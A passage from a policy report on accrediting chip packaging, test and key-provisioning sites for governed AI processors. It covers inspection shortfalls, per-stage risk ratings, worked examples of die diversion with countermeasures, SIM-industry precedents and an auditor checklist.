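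DCSA reported the shortage in 2023, when it told its superiors that it had the resources to oversee only 25% to 30% of cleared industry. Its preferred remedy included 230 more industrial security inspectors and 164 more information systems specialists. By September 2025, the Pentagon office responsible had adopted none of DCSA's proposed options, citing a lack of data and of a clear link to policy requirements. Spending on the mission rose from $103 million in 2023 to $163 million in 2025, but much of the increase went to a new computer system and headquarters posts. The mission had 329 field staff in 2025, or about one for every 38 facilities.

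These figures cover every kind of cleared contractor, including offices that hold no classified material on site. DMEA's accredited suppliers make up less than 1% of the total, and DMEA reviews them itself each year. DCSA also prioritizes facilities with critical technology or foreign ownership. The audit therefore doesn't show that inspectors have neglected chip plants in particular, but it does show what can happen when a scheme borrows its inspectors from a larger program with other priorities. A scheme for AI chips would involve far fewer sites, so it could have its own inspectors, or even station one permanently at each plant.

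Glum reports that no known malicious part has come from a DMEA-accredited supplier in more than 15 years. That is encouraging, but a well-made trojan may never be detected. The examinations most likely to find one are slow checks of each part after manufacture, and Glum counts it as an advantage of accreditation that DoD can avoid them. The record would be stronger evidence if DoD had regularly taken chips from accredited lines and searched them for changes.

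### A lighter standard for circuit boards

DMEA's program ends with the packaged and tested chip. The next step, mounting the chip on a circuit board, is covered by a separate trust standard, IPC-1791, from the electronics industry body IPC. According to PCB007 Magazine, the original proposal aimed to build on existing commercial standards, remove duplicate audits and increase competition for DoD's work. The task group that maintains the standard includes the US Navy, Lockheed Martin, Intel, Toyota and a subsidiary of the Chinese state-owned train maker CRRC. A company does not have to be certified as trustworthy to help write the standard.

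IPC's *Trusted Electronic Designer, Fabricator and Assembler Requirements* (2023) sets requirements for companies that design, make or assemble circuit boards, and for makers of cables and wire harnesses. Much of it resembles DMEA's approach. A company must have a quality system, a policy for managing risks from its own suppliers, a security officer and a chain of custody. Detailed clauses cover background checks, visitors, banned electronic devices, serial numbers, shipping and the destruction of scrap. The document also has separate provisions for changes of ownership and management, which IPC (2025) kept in the new edition it issued that December.

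The biggest difference is that IPC-1791 does not require a government facility clearance. It includes a warning not to confuse its certificate with DMEA's accreditation. A company outside the United States can also qualify if it has a sponsor and meets an alternative set of security requirements, and eligibility is not limited to a list of five countries.

For AI chips, this makes IPC-1791 a more practical starting point for board assembly, much of which takes place in countries where DCSA could not clear the staff. A board assembler needs to keep genuine processors from disappearing and stop anyone from substituting parts or loading the wrong firmware, and serial numbers, scrap records and controlled access all help with that. The standard offers weaker protection at a site that handles secret keys, where one dishonest employee can do lasting damage without removing anything from the building.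 An employer's background check is a poor substitute for a government investigation with access to intelligence files.

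## Choosing which assembly steps to accredit for an AI chip

A scheme for governed AI chips could not inspect every company that handles one, so it would have to choose which steps to cover. A useful starting point is a table from Coleman's Air Force panel, which reviewed DoD's chip security in 2023. The panel rated the risks to integrity and confidentiality at each stage of a custom chip's life.

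| Stage | Integrity risk | Confidentiality risk |
|---|---|---|
| Design | High | Depends on the program |
| Verification of the design | Medium-high | Depends on the program |
| Mask fabrication | Medium-low | Low |
| Wafer fabrication | Medium-low | Low |
| Packaging | High | Medium-high |
| Test of the finished silicon | High | Medium-high |
| Configuration and programming | High | Depends on the program |
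| Integration into a system | Depends on the program | Depends on the program |

"Depends on the program" means that the choices of the DoD office buying the chip matter more than anything inherent in the stage.

### Why fabrication scored low

The panel thought that altering a chip would have serious consequences at any stage, so its integrity ratings differ only because some attacks are more likely to succeed than others. It judged that likelihood by the attacker's capability, the value of the attack, the number of weaknesses, the time available to exploit them and the consequences of being discovered. An attacker has few opportunities in a modern wafer plant, because machines do most of the work and engineers constantly compare measurements with expected values to catch the small deviations that ruin chips. The panel concluded that changing a chip or the process there without being detected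 would be extremely difficult.

It gave less explanation for the high ratings at packaging and test, observing only that past efforts had concentrated on fabrication and done little for the most vulnerable stages. That criticism is a little harsh, since DMEA had already approved dozens of packaging and test sites by 2017. Still, the ratings are plausible, because packaging plants handle separate dies that a person can pocket, and a wrong setting leaves no physical trace that a measuring machine would detect.

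The panel advised DoD to fund design, assembly, packaging, testing and configuration, and to stop prioritizing mask and wafer security. It added that the risk is greatest in those steps, and that DoD has the most influence over them because its own contractors do or commission much of the work.

The ratings are expert judgements that the panel agreed on after four meetings and a series of briefings, some of them classified. The panel published no incident counts or probabilities to support them, and it held that nobody can measure assurance as a quantity. The table is therefore best read as a ranking by well-informed people. It is relevant to AI chips because the panel reviewed only digital custom chips made on advanced processes.

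### When the buyer may be the attacker

The panel considered an enemy who wants to sabotage or spy on a chip that DoD wants to receive intact. The buyer of a governed AI chip, however, may prefer one that has been tampered with. Ansari separates commercial, non-state and state attackers, but they may work together against governed chips. For example, a company that wants to train models without limits could get help from a government that wants it to succeed.

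The low rating for fabrication mostly applies to AI chips too. AI processors come from highly automated plants, and a change to the masks would appear in every chip made with them, including those that the designer's engineers examine. A buyer who wants 5,000 ungoverned processors has easier options. The main exception would be a government able to compel the foundry, since the foundry runs the checks that the panel found reassuring.

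The case for protecting packaging and test is stronger for governed AI chips than it was for DoD, because an evader can succeed without altering any circuits. Good dies could go missing before anyone records them, or some chips could leave with the governance feature switched off, and a colluding buyer would not report either.

The rating for integration does not apply to AI chips. DoD controls how a chip goes into a weapon, so the panel could leave that stage to each program, whereas an AI server may belong to the company whose behaviour the chip is supposed to limit. Design remains a high risk, but accrediting packaging plants does not reduce it.

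A few hundred missing dies are easy to hide among millions, but steady, high-volume production also gives inspectors a long record of normal results for comparison. The small number of firms has a drawback too, because one corrupt supervisor can affect a large share of the world's supply.

### What each site would have to control

A standard for these sites could borrow DMEA's chain-of-custody rules and some of the panel's examples, which include a set procedure for scrapped wafers and independent verification of wafer-test results.

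**Wafer test** determines which dies count as good, so it is the first place where a good die can disappear by being recorded as a reject. A die with a dead compute counter will also pass if the test program tests the arithmetic circuits thoroughly but barely tests the governance circuit. The standard should require a test program approved by the designer, and the tester should send its raw results directly to the designer so that nobody at the site can edit them first. Inspectors should be suspicious if rejects rise at one test house while similar wafers test normally elsewhere.

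During **packaging**, someone could use a die from outside the approved batch or assemble extra processors without recording them, and the contents of a package are hard to see afterwards. The plant should therefore read the identity of each die and memory stack as the machine places it, and link it to the package's serial number. For classified chips, one of the panel's examples is to keep the packaging tools in a secure room. That seems excessive for a commercial processor whose layout is not a military secret. Controlled access, with cameras on the placement machines and reject bins, would probably be enough.

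The memory provides a second count that the packaging plant does not control, because memory makers know how many stacks they delivered and every useful AI processor needs them. If a plant uses more memory than its recorded output and rejects explain, it may be making unrecorded processors. The panel also noted that an unexpected delay in a batch might mean that someone had an opportunity to tamper with it.

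**Final test** should show that the governance feature works in the chip as it will ship, which an ordinary performance test won't show. The panel recommended negative testing for critical chips, which here would mean checking that the processor blocks what it should block, such as running at full speed on an expired licence. Designers also need some chips with open debugging access, and the site should number these, keep them apart from normal stock and account for each one. An independent laboratory could repeat the tests on a small random sample. A chip that passed at the plant but fails in the laboratory would point to a bad test program or a false record. Keys and permanent settings may go in at this step or at wafer test, and they need stricter protection than anything else at the site.

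At **board assembly** the processor is finished, but the parts around it can still undermine it. A governance feature may rely on firmware stored in a separate chip, or on a guarantee processor mounted elsewhere on the board. The assembler should check the firmware's signature and compare each board with the approved design, using cameras, and X-rays where solder hides the connections. IPC-1791's requirements on serial numbers, access and scrap would cover much of the rest. The records should show whether each processor that arrived at the plant is on a board, in the scrap log or in stock, so that missing ones can be identified.

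**Server integration** adds the risk that a whole working machine goes to the wrong customer. Before shipment, the server maker should have each processor produce a signed report of its identity and firmware, and should record the processor's server, buyer and destination. If a processor never reports from its declared data centre, that is grounds for a visit. A dishonest owner can evade this check by disconnecting a server and saying that it broke, so the check works much better if the owner must return or account for broken processors.

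### Following 60,000 dies

A worked example shows how much a plant could lose without noticing. In this example, a foundry makes 1,000 wafers with 60 dies on each, or 60,000 dies in total. If 70% pass wafer test, 42,000 are good and 18,000 are scrap. For simplicity, each finished processor is assumed to contain one die. If 95% of the good dies survive packaging, the plant finishes 39,900 processors and rejects 2,100.

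Suppose someone marks 1% of the good dies as scrap and steals them. The recorded yield would fall from 70% to 69.3%, a loss of 420 dies. Yields often vary that much between batches for innocent reasons, so the drop alone would not raise suspicion. If another plant packaged the stolen dies, also at 95% yield, it would produce 399 processors that appear in no official record. Finding a plant that can join the dies to fast memory is difficult, although a state could arrange it more easily than a company.

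Six such runs would produce 2,394 processors, nearly as many as the 2,400 chips in the smuggling case that CNAS described. But a thief taking 1% of good dies could fill a cluster of 100,000 only after more than 10 million had been made. To fill it faster, the thief would have to take a larger share, and the loss would start to show in the yield.

The obvious defence is to check that good dies and scrap add up to the starting number of dies. The mask fixes how many dies each wafer carries, so nobody at the test house can change the starting figure of 60,000. If the thief has already removed the 420 dies, the records show 18,420 pieces of scrap but the bin contains only 18,000.

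A careful thief would refill the bin with worthless dies from another run. To prevent that, each die needs an identity before anyone cuts the wafer. Coleman's panel recommended giving chips a permanent identity and enrolling it in a secure database as early in production as practical, mainly to defend against counterfeits. Wafer test is a convenient time to do this, because the tester is already connected to each die and the die's position on the wafer is known. Some dead dies will not respond to a tester, so the scheme would also need a physical mark that a camera can read.

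While the mislabelled dies are still in the scrap bin, the counts and identities both look correct, so an inspector can find them only by retesting the scrap. The 420 good dies make up about 2.3% of the 18,420, so a random sample of 200 has roughly a 99% chance of including at least one. Testers also reject some good dies by mistake, so the inspector would need to know the plant's usual error rate, and might need a larger sample, to distinguish theft from error.

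After that, the plant should destroy the scrap promptly, because longer storage gives thieves more time to take it. A witness who does not work for the plant should watch the destruction and check the identities against the list.

The 2,100 packaging rejects need even closer attention, because each contains a die that passed wafer test. A package may fail because of one bad memory connection while the processor inside still works. These rejects contain five times as many potentially usable dies as the thief mislabelled.

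The number of rejects depends on the plant. *TSMC touts advanced packaging, 2nm progress at tech symposium* (Chang and Chao, 2026) reported yields above 98% for TSMC's largest current packages and about 90% for a competing Intel technology. In this example, those yields would mean fewer than 840 rejects at TSMC and about 4,200 at Intel.

A package can also contain several processor dies. TSMC (2026) plans to produce one in 2028 that holds about ten large compute dies and 20 memory stacks. A single rejected package could then contain about ten working dies, so the plant would have to record what happens to each die, not just count packages.

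### Where the packaging happens in 2026

Most of the important sites are in Taiwan. The leading packaging method is TSMC's chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS), which joins processor dies to stacked memory. For its Vera Rubin generation, NVIDIA names TSMC, ASE's packaging company Siliconware Precision Industries (SPIL) and the test specialist KYEC among its main chip partners in Taiwan.

TSMC calls its packaging plants "advanced backend fabs". TSMC (2025) gives addresses for one in Chiayi and one in Tainan, and a 2022 list from TSMC includes five others, in Hsinchu, Tainan, Taoyuan, Taichung and Miaoli. Some of these seven may work mainly on phone chips or other products. According to AsiaOne's *TSMC to add 2 advanced chip packaging plants in Chiayi* (2026), the first plant in Chiayi was in mass production by July, the second was close to it, and builders had broken ground on the third and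 fourth.

SPIL opened its Tan-Ke plant in Taichung in January 2025, with NVIDIA's chief executive at the ceremony (ABC News, *Taiwan takes a further step in production of AI chips*). In August 2026 it began building a roughly $3.1 billion CoWoS plant in Yunlin County (Focus Taiwan, *SPIL breaks ground on advanced IC packaging, testing plant in Yunlin*, 2026).

The United States is some way behind. TSMC plans to open a packaging plant in Arizona by 2029 (Brown, *TSMC Unveils New A13 Process Node and CoWoS Roadmap*, 2026). In the meantime, it agreed in June to buy packaging and testing from Amkor as part of an Arizona supply chain (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC, Amkor sign 10-year deal to boost advanced chip packaging in U.S*, 2026). A month later, NVIDIA agreed to a $1.5 billion deal with Amkor that includes advance payment for Amkor's US expansion (Reuters, *Nvidia, Amkor strike $1.5 billion chip packaging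 deal*, 2026).

Based on these names, a scheme for NVIDIA's processors would probably have to cover ten to fifteen packaging and test sites today. That counts TSMC's seven, a few belonging to SPIL and KYEC, and Amkor's in Arizona as its new lines start up. Other designers also depend heavily on TSMC, so including their chips would probably add only a few more. The number could be lower if designers agreed to send governed chips through selected plants, but packaging is in short supply, so they would be reluctant to give up any capacity.

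The industry association SEMI (2026) gives a much higher figure. Of the more than 820 assembly and test facilities in its database, more than 170 list AI and high-performance computing among their markets. Many of those presumably package networking parts, power chips or less advanced processors, so this count is better treated as an upper limit than as an estimate.

Any list would need frequent revision. *TSMC Symposium* (Brown, 2026) reports that in May 2026 TSMC had 18 plants under construction or recently begun, five of them for advanced packaging. *Taiwan OSATs expand non-China capacity with US and SEA push* (Wang, 2026) reported in July that ASE, SPIL and KYEC are also expanding outside Taiwan and China. If approval took three years, the list would always be out of date.

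The concentration at TSMC also makes the die count a weaker check. When one company makes the wafers, tests them and packages the dies, it keeps the records on both sides of each handover, and matching figures from one company are weaker evidence than matching figures from two. The designer's test data and the memory makers' delivery records therefore matter most at the sites that are otherwise easiest to inspect.

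### A minimum set or a wider one

At a minimum, accreditation would cover every site that tests the wafers, packages the dies, runs the final test or loads keys and settings. The foundry's fabrication lines could be left out as long as the foundry reported how many wafers it made. This choice follows the panel's ranking and suits a feature built into the main die. Mistakes at the accredited sites are often irreversible and hard to detect later, and ten to fifteen sites are few enough to station a permanent inspector at each.

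Faults introduced at later steps are easier to catch. A data centre can replace bad firmware on a board, and a regulator can request a fresh signed measurement from a processor months after it left the server factory, but neither remedy helps if the processor never received an identity.

A wider set would add the board assemblers and server makers. NVIDIA's main manufacturing partners in Taiwan include Foxconn, Pegatron, Quanta, Wistron and Inventec, and components for its Vera Rubin racks come from 25 factory sites there. Including plants in other countries, the total could easily pass 40 sites. Accrediting them would help against diversion, since a finished server is far easier to sell than a loose die. But it would not have stopped the smuggler in CNAS's example, who moved the processors after installation.

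If the governance feature is on the main die, accrediting only the minimum set of steps looks like the better choice. Board and server makers would only have to report the identity of every processor they receive, install, ship or scrap. DCSA's inspection backlog suggests that a program that approved 40 sites could end up visiting them rarely. But if the governance hardware is a separate part, such as a retrofitted network card, the factory that attaches it needs the same scrutiny as a packaging plant.

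## Loading keys and fixing settings at an approved site

A test machine, a small server and a secure device for storing keys can be enough to provision every processor in a factory with its identity and permanent settings. An attacker who controls that equipment, or the files it uses, can defeat a governance feature on a whole production run without changing the chips' circuits.

The key that signs certificates is the most valuable target for a thief. Each governed processor would have its own secret key and a certificate, which is a signed statement from the designer that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip. Stealing one processor's key would let a thief impersonate only that processor, whereas the certificate-signing key would let them create any number of false identities, including one under the serial number of a smuggled processor.

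A wrong setting can do as much damage. Caliptra, an open-source root of trust for data-centre chips, has a one-bit fuse that turns off the check on firmware version numbers, according to documentation from the industry group CHIPS Alliance. If that fuse is blown, a processor could accept firmware that the designer signed years earlier, including versions with known security holes. If the wrong value gets into the plant's settings file, every chip in the batch will have the same fault.

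### From blank fuses to a working identity

CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* describes a typical procedure. A chip passes through a series of states, such as testing, manufacturing and production, which determine what anyone can do through its test and debug ports. The chip records its state in fuses, so it can't return to an earlier state, and some state changes require a password-like token.

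The chip starts with blank fuses. The tester unlocks it, checks that its circuits work and writes the tokens for later moves. If the next step is at another site, the tester can lock the chip again for the journey.

The tester then moves the chip into the manufacturing state and starts a sequence that stores a unique secret in the fuses. The chip derives a private and a public key from this secret. The tester also writes fingerprints of the public keys that the chip will use to check its firmware. If someone substitutes the fingerprint of their own key, the chip will treat their firmware as genuine.

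Next, the chip produces a certificate request containing its public key, along with a code showing that the request came from a chip rather than another computer. The tester passes both to a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that can use a key without revealing it. The HSM checks the code and signs the certificate.

The tester also loads the first firmware. In *Device Provisioning*, the procedure for OpenTitan, another open-source root of trust, the chip then restarts and the tester checks that the chip's key matches its certificate. The factory sends the certificate to a registry, where buyers can look it up.

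Moving the chip into the production state closes its test and debug ports. If the secret is loaded while a port is still open, a technician might be able to read it out. OpenTitan's *Device Life Cycle* describes hardware that prevents certain root secrets from being stored while the test functions are open. With Caliptra, engineers can reopen debugging on a finished chip if they have a private key that matches one of up to eight public keys recorded in its fuses. If a designer puts the same public keys in every chip, anyone who stole one of the matching private keys could reopen debugging on all of them.

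Finally, the plant compares the number of certificates with the number of finished chips. If it finished 39,900 processors, as in the earlier example, but the HSM logged 40,100 signatures, the plant has to account for the other 200. Some may belong to chips that failed a later test, or to requests that the tester repeated after an error. Each extra certificate is still a valid identity that someone could misuse, so the designer should revoke it. Like the wafer-test results, the log should go straight to the designer.

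### Three ways to handle the secret

In the first design, equipment outside the chip creates the secret and injects it. OpenTitan's version uses a server with an HSM, which encrypts each secret for one particular chip, so the test machine that passes it on cannot read it. OpenTitan does not trust the foundry or the packaging company to keep secrets, so the server is the only factory equipment that handles them, but it handles the secret of every chip. Accreditation adds control over who can enter the room, change the server's software or take the server away.

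OpenTitan also assumes that the foundry will not collude with the packaging company to defeat the check that a chip is genuine. Its designers have considered some mitigations, but the assumption is weak for AI processors because TSMC often both makes and packages them.

The packaging company SPIL already loads secret data that it cannot read into chips. According to GSMA's *Certificate* (2024) for a SPIL plant in Taichung, a customer sends encrypted data to the customer's own computers at the plant, and the data stays encrypted until the chip's loader writes it into the chip. The auditors did not examine key handling at the plant, because the customer controls it. The certificate depends on a separate approval of the Qualcomm site in San Diego that generates the data. A scheme for AI chips would likewise have to inspect both the packaging plant and the site where the chip's designer generates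 keys.

It is safer for the chip to generate its own secret from an internal source of random numbers. Only the public key leaves the chip, so nobody at the site handles a secret they could copy. This works only if the debug port is closed and the random numbers are good, because a faulty source could give several chips the same key, or keys that an attacker can guess. In OpenTitan's version, the server on the factory floor can still sign certificates, so an intruder could use it to certify a fake chip. Accreditation still helps to protect the signing key, ensure that each request comes from a real chip, and check the settings.

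A designer can keep the signing key out of the factory by certifying chips after delivery. *Provisioning Flows for Caliptra Subsystem*, a set of slides by Trippel, Munjal and other Google and Microsoft engineers, describes a chip that ships with its secret but no signed certificate. The manufacturer securely sends the certificate requests to the buyer, who signs them when the chips arrive. Similarly, the managers of the military satellite-navigation chip arranged to load its sensitive functions after manufacture.

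The buyer of a governed AI chip might try to evade the rules, so the designer or a regulator would have to sign the chip's certificate instead. The processor would also have to run slowly, or not at all, until it received that certificate. Stolen dies would then be worth much less, because nobody would activate them.

Activation after delivery still depends on the factory's records, because the activation service takes no part in making the chips and must use the factory's list of which public keys belong to real processors. If a corrupt employee adds 400 keys to the list, the service may activate 400 processors that officially do not exist. *Chip Traceability Viewpoint* (Andersen, Eilertson and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that cloud companies must verify that their hardware is authentic but cannot do so alone.

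The best choice for AI chips is probably to generate the secret inside the chip and certify it after delivery. An accredited site would then have to set the fuses correctly and keep an accurate list, but it would hold no key worth stealing. The main drawback is that an outage at the activation service could leave new chips idle.

### How the phone and card industries approve sites

DMEA has no type of accreditation for provisioning, but the mobile phone industry certifies sites for very similar work. The chip in a SIM card, called a UICC, holds a secret key that identifies the subscriber to the network. The GSMA, the trade association for mobile operators, has auditors inspect the plants that load these keys. Under GSMA's *Security Accreditation Scheme for UICC Production* (2023), a site can seek approval for generating the secret data, loading it into chips, managing certificates or packaging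 the chips afterwards.

Two auditors from different companies visit the site, review documents, interview staff and test the controls. A first certificate normally lasts one year and a renewal lasts two. A plant that has not started production can get a nine-month provisional certificate after a four-day audit. To get a full certificate, it must then show at least six weeks of continuous production and pass a second audit, normally two days long. If a company applies three months ahead, the GSMA tries to schedule the audit within four weeks of the requested date. A similar timetable would suit AI chips much better than the seven-year wait at Malta.

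GSMA's *SAS for UICC Production (SAS-UP)* listed 67 approved sites in April 2024. They included plants belonging to ASE, Amkor and SPIL, so some of the companies that package AI processors have already been through this kind of audit. But 17 of the 67 certificates were based on a remote audit or a temporary extension, and neither is a good substitute for a site visit when the main danger is an insider.

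The GSMA enforces its site approvals through certificates. An eSIM is a SIM that can download its subscription over the network, and operators' servers accept one only if its manufacturer has a certificate from one of the GSMA's root authorities. Only approved sites can get this certificate. The product must also pass hardware, software and functional checks, according to GSMA's *eSIM Compliance Report 2025* (2025). A scheme for AI chips could copy this approach. If the designer refused to certify processors from unapproved plants, licence servers would reject them automatically, and inspectors would not have to find them.

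Smart-card makers also use site certification under Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating product security. An evaluation normally covers the places where engineers develop and manufacture the product. Common Criteria's *Supporting Document* explains that certifying a site separately lets several product evaluations reuse the result. TrustCB's *Site Certification*, one certification body's version of the scheme, is open to any site involved in developing or producing a certified product, and covers the site's security processes, configuration management and handling of vulnerabilities. This would suit a packaging plant that works for several AI chip designers, since each designer could rely on the same audit. Several bodies issue these certificates, so it is hard to give a total comparable to the GSMA's 67.

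Payment-card companies used to set their own rules for the factories that make their cards. In 2013, their joint standards body, the PCI Security Standards Council, replaced these with a single set, according to its *What are the Card Production Logical and Physical Security Requirements?* The rules cover preparing card data, loading it into chips and managing the keys. Under *PCI Card Production Logical Security Requirements* (2015), factories must encrypt secret data whenever they store or send it, and decrypt it only for as long as the work requires. They may not decrypt cardholder data on a network connected to the internet. The council publishes no product listing for these rules, so outsiders cannot easily check or count the approved factories. For AI chips, a public list like the GSMA's would be better, because buyers and foreign governments would want to check it.

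### The attack on Gemalto's SIM keys

In February 2015, The Intercept reported that British and American intelligence agencies had hacked Gemalto, the leading maker of SIM cards, in 2010 and 2011. The story relied on documents from former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, according to DW's *Gemalto admits it NSA/GCHQ hack* (2015). The agencies allegedly wanted to steal the secret keys in SIM cards, which would let them listen to phone calls without an operator's help.

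Gemalto (2015) published its findings six days after the story. It concluded that the operation had probably happened but that the attackers had reached only its office networks, and it found no breach of the separate networks that handled SIM production. In June 2010, it had detected someone trying to spy on the office network at a French site. A month later, attackers posing as Gemalto emailed malicious software to a mobile operator. They also tried to get into the computers of Gemalto employees who dealt with customers.

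Gemalto said the agencies had tried to intercept keys on their way from SIM makers to operators. By then Gemalto normally used a secure transfer system, but some other suppliers and operators did not. In the leaked documents, only 38 of 1,719 key exchanges came from SIM makers. The interception had failed against Pakistani networks, whose operators used Gemalto's secure system. Gemalto had never supplied the Somali operator that reportedly lost 300,000 keys.

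Six days is a short time to investigate events from four or five years earlier, and Gemalto had a strong commercial reason to reassure its customers. Its failure to find a breach of the production networks is therefore weak evidence that none occurred. The explanation about transfers is more convincing because details in the leaked documents support it.

Gemalto probably had some accreditation in 2010. It said that outside organisations regularly audited and certified its infrastructure and processes, but did not name a scheme. The GSMA's 2024 list included a Gemalto plant in South Africa and several plants of Thales, which bought Gemalto in 2019, but it does not show which sites had certificates in 2010. If the production sites were certified then, their controls may well have worked, while the attackers went after email and file transfers instead.

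AI chips can avoid part of this problem. A mobile operator needs its own copy of a SIM's secret key to recognise the card, so someone has to send the key from one company to another. A governed AI chip can sign its reports with a private key that never leaves it, and a regulator needs only the public key to check them. Someone who intercepts the public key cannot use it to impersonate the chip. The factory still has to protect the list of public keys from tampering.

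### A key from a certified eSIM

A more recent leak involved Kigen, which makes software for eSIMs. In March 2025, the research lab Security Explorations sent Kigen proof that it had extracted the private key from one of the company's cards. The lab's *eSIM security* describes how the researchers used this one key to download unencrypted subscription profiles from operators including AT&T, Vodafone and China Mobile. They had bought the subscriptions themselves, but the profiles contained secrets that operators expect the chip to protect. They also altered an Orange profile and loaded it onto another card, where it worked normally. They said the operator had no way to detect the change.

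The card had passed through several layers of certification. Its Infineon chip had a high Common Criteria rating, and Kigen had two production sites, in Dublin and Noida, on the GSMA's 2024 list. The researchers got the key by installing a malicious program on the card and exploiting flaws in the software that runs the card's programs. Nothing suggests that either production site leaked it.

Part of the failure resembles a provisioning error. Cards contained a profile for radio testing, and the keys for installing programs through it were publicly known. Kigen's security bulletin *KGNSB-07-2025* (2025) attributes the vulnerability to this profile and advises against using it in production. Leaving it on a finished card is much like leaving a debug port open. The researchers argue that the test profile was only one way in and that the software flaws were the real cause. They also found that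 Kigen cards sold under different brands shared a key, a mistake that an audit of provisioning should catch.

Kigen said it had sent a patch to millions of eSIMs. Its Dublin site remains approved for managing subscriptions until June 2027, according to GSMA's *Security Accreditation Scheme (SAS) Subscription Management (SM)* (2026). Keeping the approval is defensible, since a software flaw does not mean a site is badly run. But the case is a reason to design AI chips so that one extracted key compromises only one processor. The researchers noted that a card's certificate could be valid for 100 years, which is far too long unless the designer can revoke it.

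### A checklist for the auditor

The following checks are for a packaging or test site that provisions governed AI chips. Auditors should carry them out on live production and make some visits unannounced. The GSMA's rules for new plants are a useful guide to the size of test batches, which should normally run to thousands of chips because auditors can learn little about normal work from a few dozen carefully handled ones.

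1. **Signing keys.** List every key that can sign certificates, firmware or requests to reopen debugging, and everyone who can use it. Ask one employee to sign something alone. The HSM should refuse until a second person approves.
2. **Chip secrets.** Provision some test chips with known secrets, then search the test machine, its logs and its network traffic for them. No readable copy should turn up. If the chips generate their own secrets, confirm that no command will export one.
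3. **Genuine requests.** Send the HSM a certificate request from an ordinary computer. It should reject it.
4. **Unique identities.** Search the registry for repeated serial numbers and public keys. Check whether any other secret is the same on chips that should differ.
5. **Permanent settings.** Take finished chips from several batches and compare their fuses with the designer's approved values. Look especially at the firmware keys, the debug keys and the fuse that controls version checks.
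6. **Firmware.** Try to load unsigned firmware, then an old signed version with a known flaw. The chip should reject both.
7. **Test access.** Try every test and debug port on finished chips, using default passwords and any publicly known keys.
8. **Certificate count.** Compare the HSM's own log with the numbers of chips that passed, failed, shipped or remain in stock. The designer should revoke every certificate that does not belong to a usable chip.
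9. **Rejects and returns.** Pick some chips that failed after receiving an identity. Confirm that the site erased their secrets or destroyed them, and that their certificates no longer work.
10. **File transfers.** Follow a settings file and a list of public keys all the way between the designer and the factory. Both should carry signatures, any secret data should stay encrypted, and neither route should depend on office email.
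11. **Other sites.** Identify every outside office, data centre or key-generating site that the process relies on, and check when someone last audited it.
12. **Response to a leak.** Tell the site that a signing key has leaked and time the response. Staff should be able to stop signing, identify the affected chips and notify the designer that day.

The GSMA gives a new site three months to correct faults found in its first audit. That is reasonable for faults such as incomplete training records, but if an auditor finds an exposed signing key or a certificate that nobody can explain, the site should stop provisioning immediately, and the designer should hold back chips from the affected batches until someone has checked them.

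## Checking commercial production by its data

DefenceTalk's *US Defense Adopts ‘Zero Trust’ Approach to Buying Microelectronics* (2020), a reprint of a DoD article, reports that Mark Lewis, DoD's director of research and engineering for modernization, said in May 2020 that the trusted foundry model had failed. He argued that DoD buys so few chips that the foundries following its rules could not justify new investment, and some of the chips they sold it were two generations behind the commercial state of the art. He also thought that approval guarded against the wrong people, because the biggest threats often come from insiders DoD has already cleared. DoD would now try to buy the newest commercial technology, assume none of it was safe, and validate everything before use.

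Lewis understated the delay. The approved process was still 32 nm, while NVIDIA's new A100 used 7 nm, a gap of about four generations. The case for change rested mainly on the age of the approved technology, since Lewis discussed insiders only in general terms and did not point to a compromised chip from an accredited supplier.

Lisa Porter, then a deputy under secretary at DoD, had made a similar case a year earlier in *The U.S. Defense Department's New Thinking on Microelectronics Security* (Porter, 2019). She put the performance gain from 130 nm to 10 nm at five to ten times, and argued that a security policy that keeps DoD on old technology does not make it secure. She thought DoD should base how far it trusts a chip on data, "not perimeters", but still saw a use for trusted foundries in supplying older kinds of chip.

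### What zero trust means for a chip

Zero trust comes from computer security. Companies used to focus on keeping attackers out of the office network, and anyone who got in could often move around freely. Under zero trust, a company assumes an attacker is already inside, checks each request for a file or service, and grants only the access the task needs. A chip buyer who follows the same policy assumes no factory is safe, however well guarded, and relies on checking the part and its production data.

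The defence industry doubted that the idea would transfer so easily. NDIA's *Zero Trust for Hardware Supply Chains* (2021) points out that networks have many redundant routes, whereas a chip buyer may have only a few possible suppliers. An administrator can cut off an infected laptop in minutes and send a software fix. Nobody can rewrite a chip's circuits after manufacture, so a buyer who finds a bad batch has to destroy it and wait for another. It is also impossible to test for every unintended thing a chip might do.

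NDIA called zero trust for hardware unproven, with unknown costs and effectiveness, and warned that a careless version could give buyers a false sense of security. It added that monitoring a foundry does not oblige it to accept DoD's orders. Two of the paper's eleven principal authors worked for GlobalFoundries, which stood to lose business if DoD stopped requiring accredited suppliers. Still, DoD's own trials later ran into several of the problems the paper predicted.

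The NDIA paper compared data checks with a government-owned plant, which would finish wafers begun elsewhere and need new public money every year, and with a larger program of accredited suppliers. Checking commercial production would take the most effort, because it needs new standards and companies throughout the supply chain that are willing to share information. But it could cover every kind of chip, including those in consumer products. The paper recommended using data checks to strengthen the accredited suppliers rather than replace them.

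### How production data can expose tampering

Department of Defense OIG's *Evaluation of the Department of Defense’s Transition from a Trusted Foundry Model* (October 2020) still referred to DoD's method as a "zero-trust model", but DoD soon came to call it quantifiable assurance. Chipmakers already measure almost every step of production. Under this method, the buyer asks for some of those measurements and searches them for signs of tampering.

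Coleman's panel gave several examples of what a reviewer might look for, including an unexplained delay. Wafers travel through a plant in batches called lots, and the plant's computers record when each lot enters and leaves a machine. Suppose lots usually wait four hours between two steps and one waits thirty. If the machine broke down, other lots will have waited too and there will be a repair record. If only one lot was delayed, someone may have taken it aside.

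A reviewer can check for overproduction by comparing the number of wafers that the machines printed with a customer's masks against the number delivered, scrapped or still in the plant. If the machines printed 1,030 wafers and the customer can account for only 1,000, somebody may be able to sell chips from the other 30.

A reviewer can also check whether the plant treated one customer's lot differently. Lots made on the same process should have nearly the same machine settings and produce similar measurements. An extra step or an odd setting that appears only in one customer's lots needs an explanation.

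The design needs its own checks, because the factory will build a trojan already in the layout file as a normal part of the chip. Blocks bought from other firms are a particular worry. Reviewers can check each block's verification file against the list of blocks and the floorplan, which shows where each block sits. A region of the chip that matches nothing on the list is suspicious. This won't reveal a trojan that was already inside a purchased block, so someone also has to examine the block itself. Engineers can make later insertion harder by laying out the circuits with little empty space for extra ones.

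All these checks raise questions, most of which will have innocent answers. How useful the checks are depends on whether the plant can answer quickly and whether anyone can confirm its answers from records the plant does not control.

### The GPS chip that became a precedent

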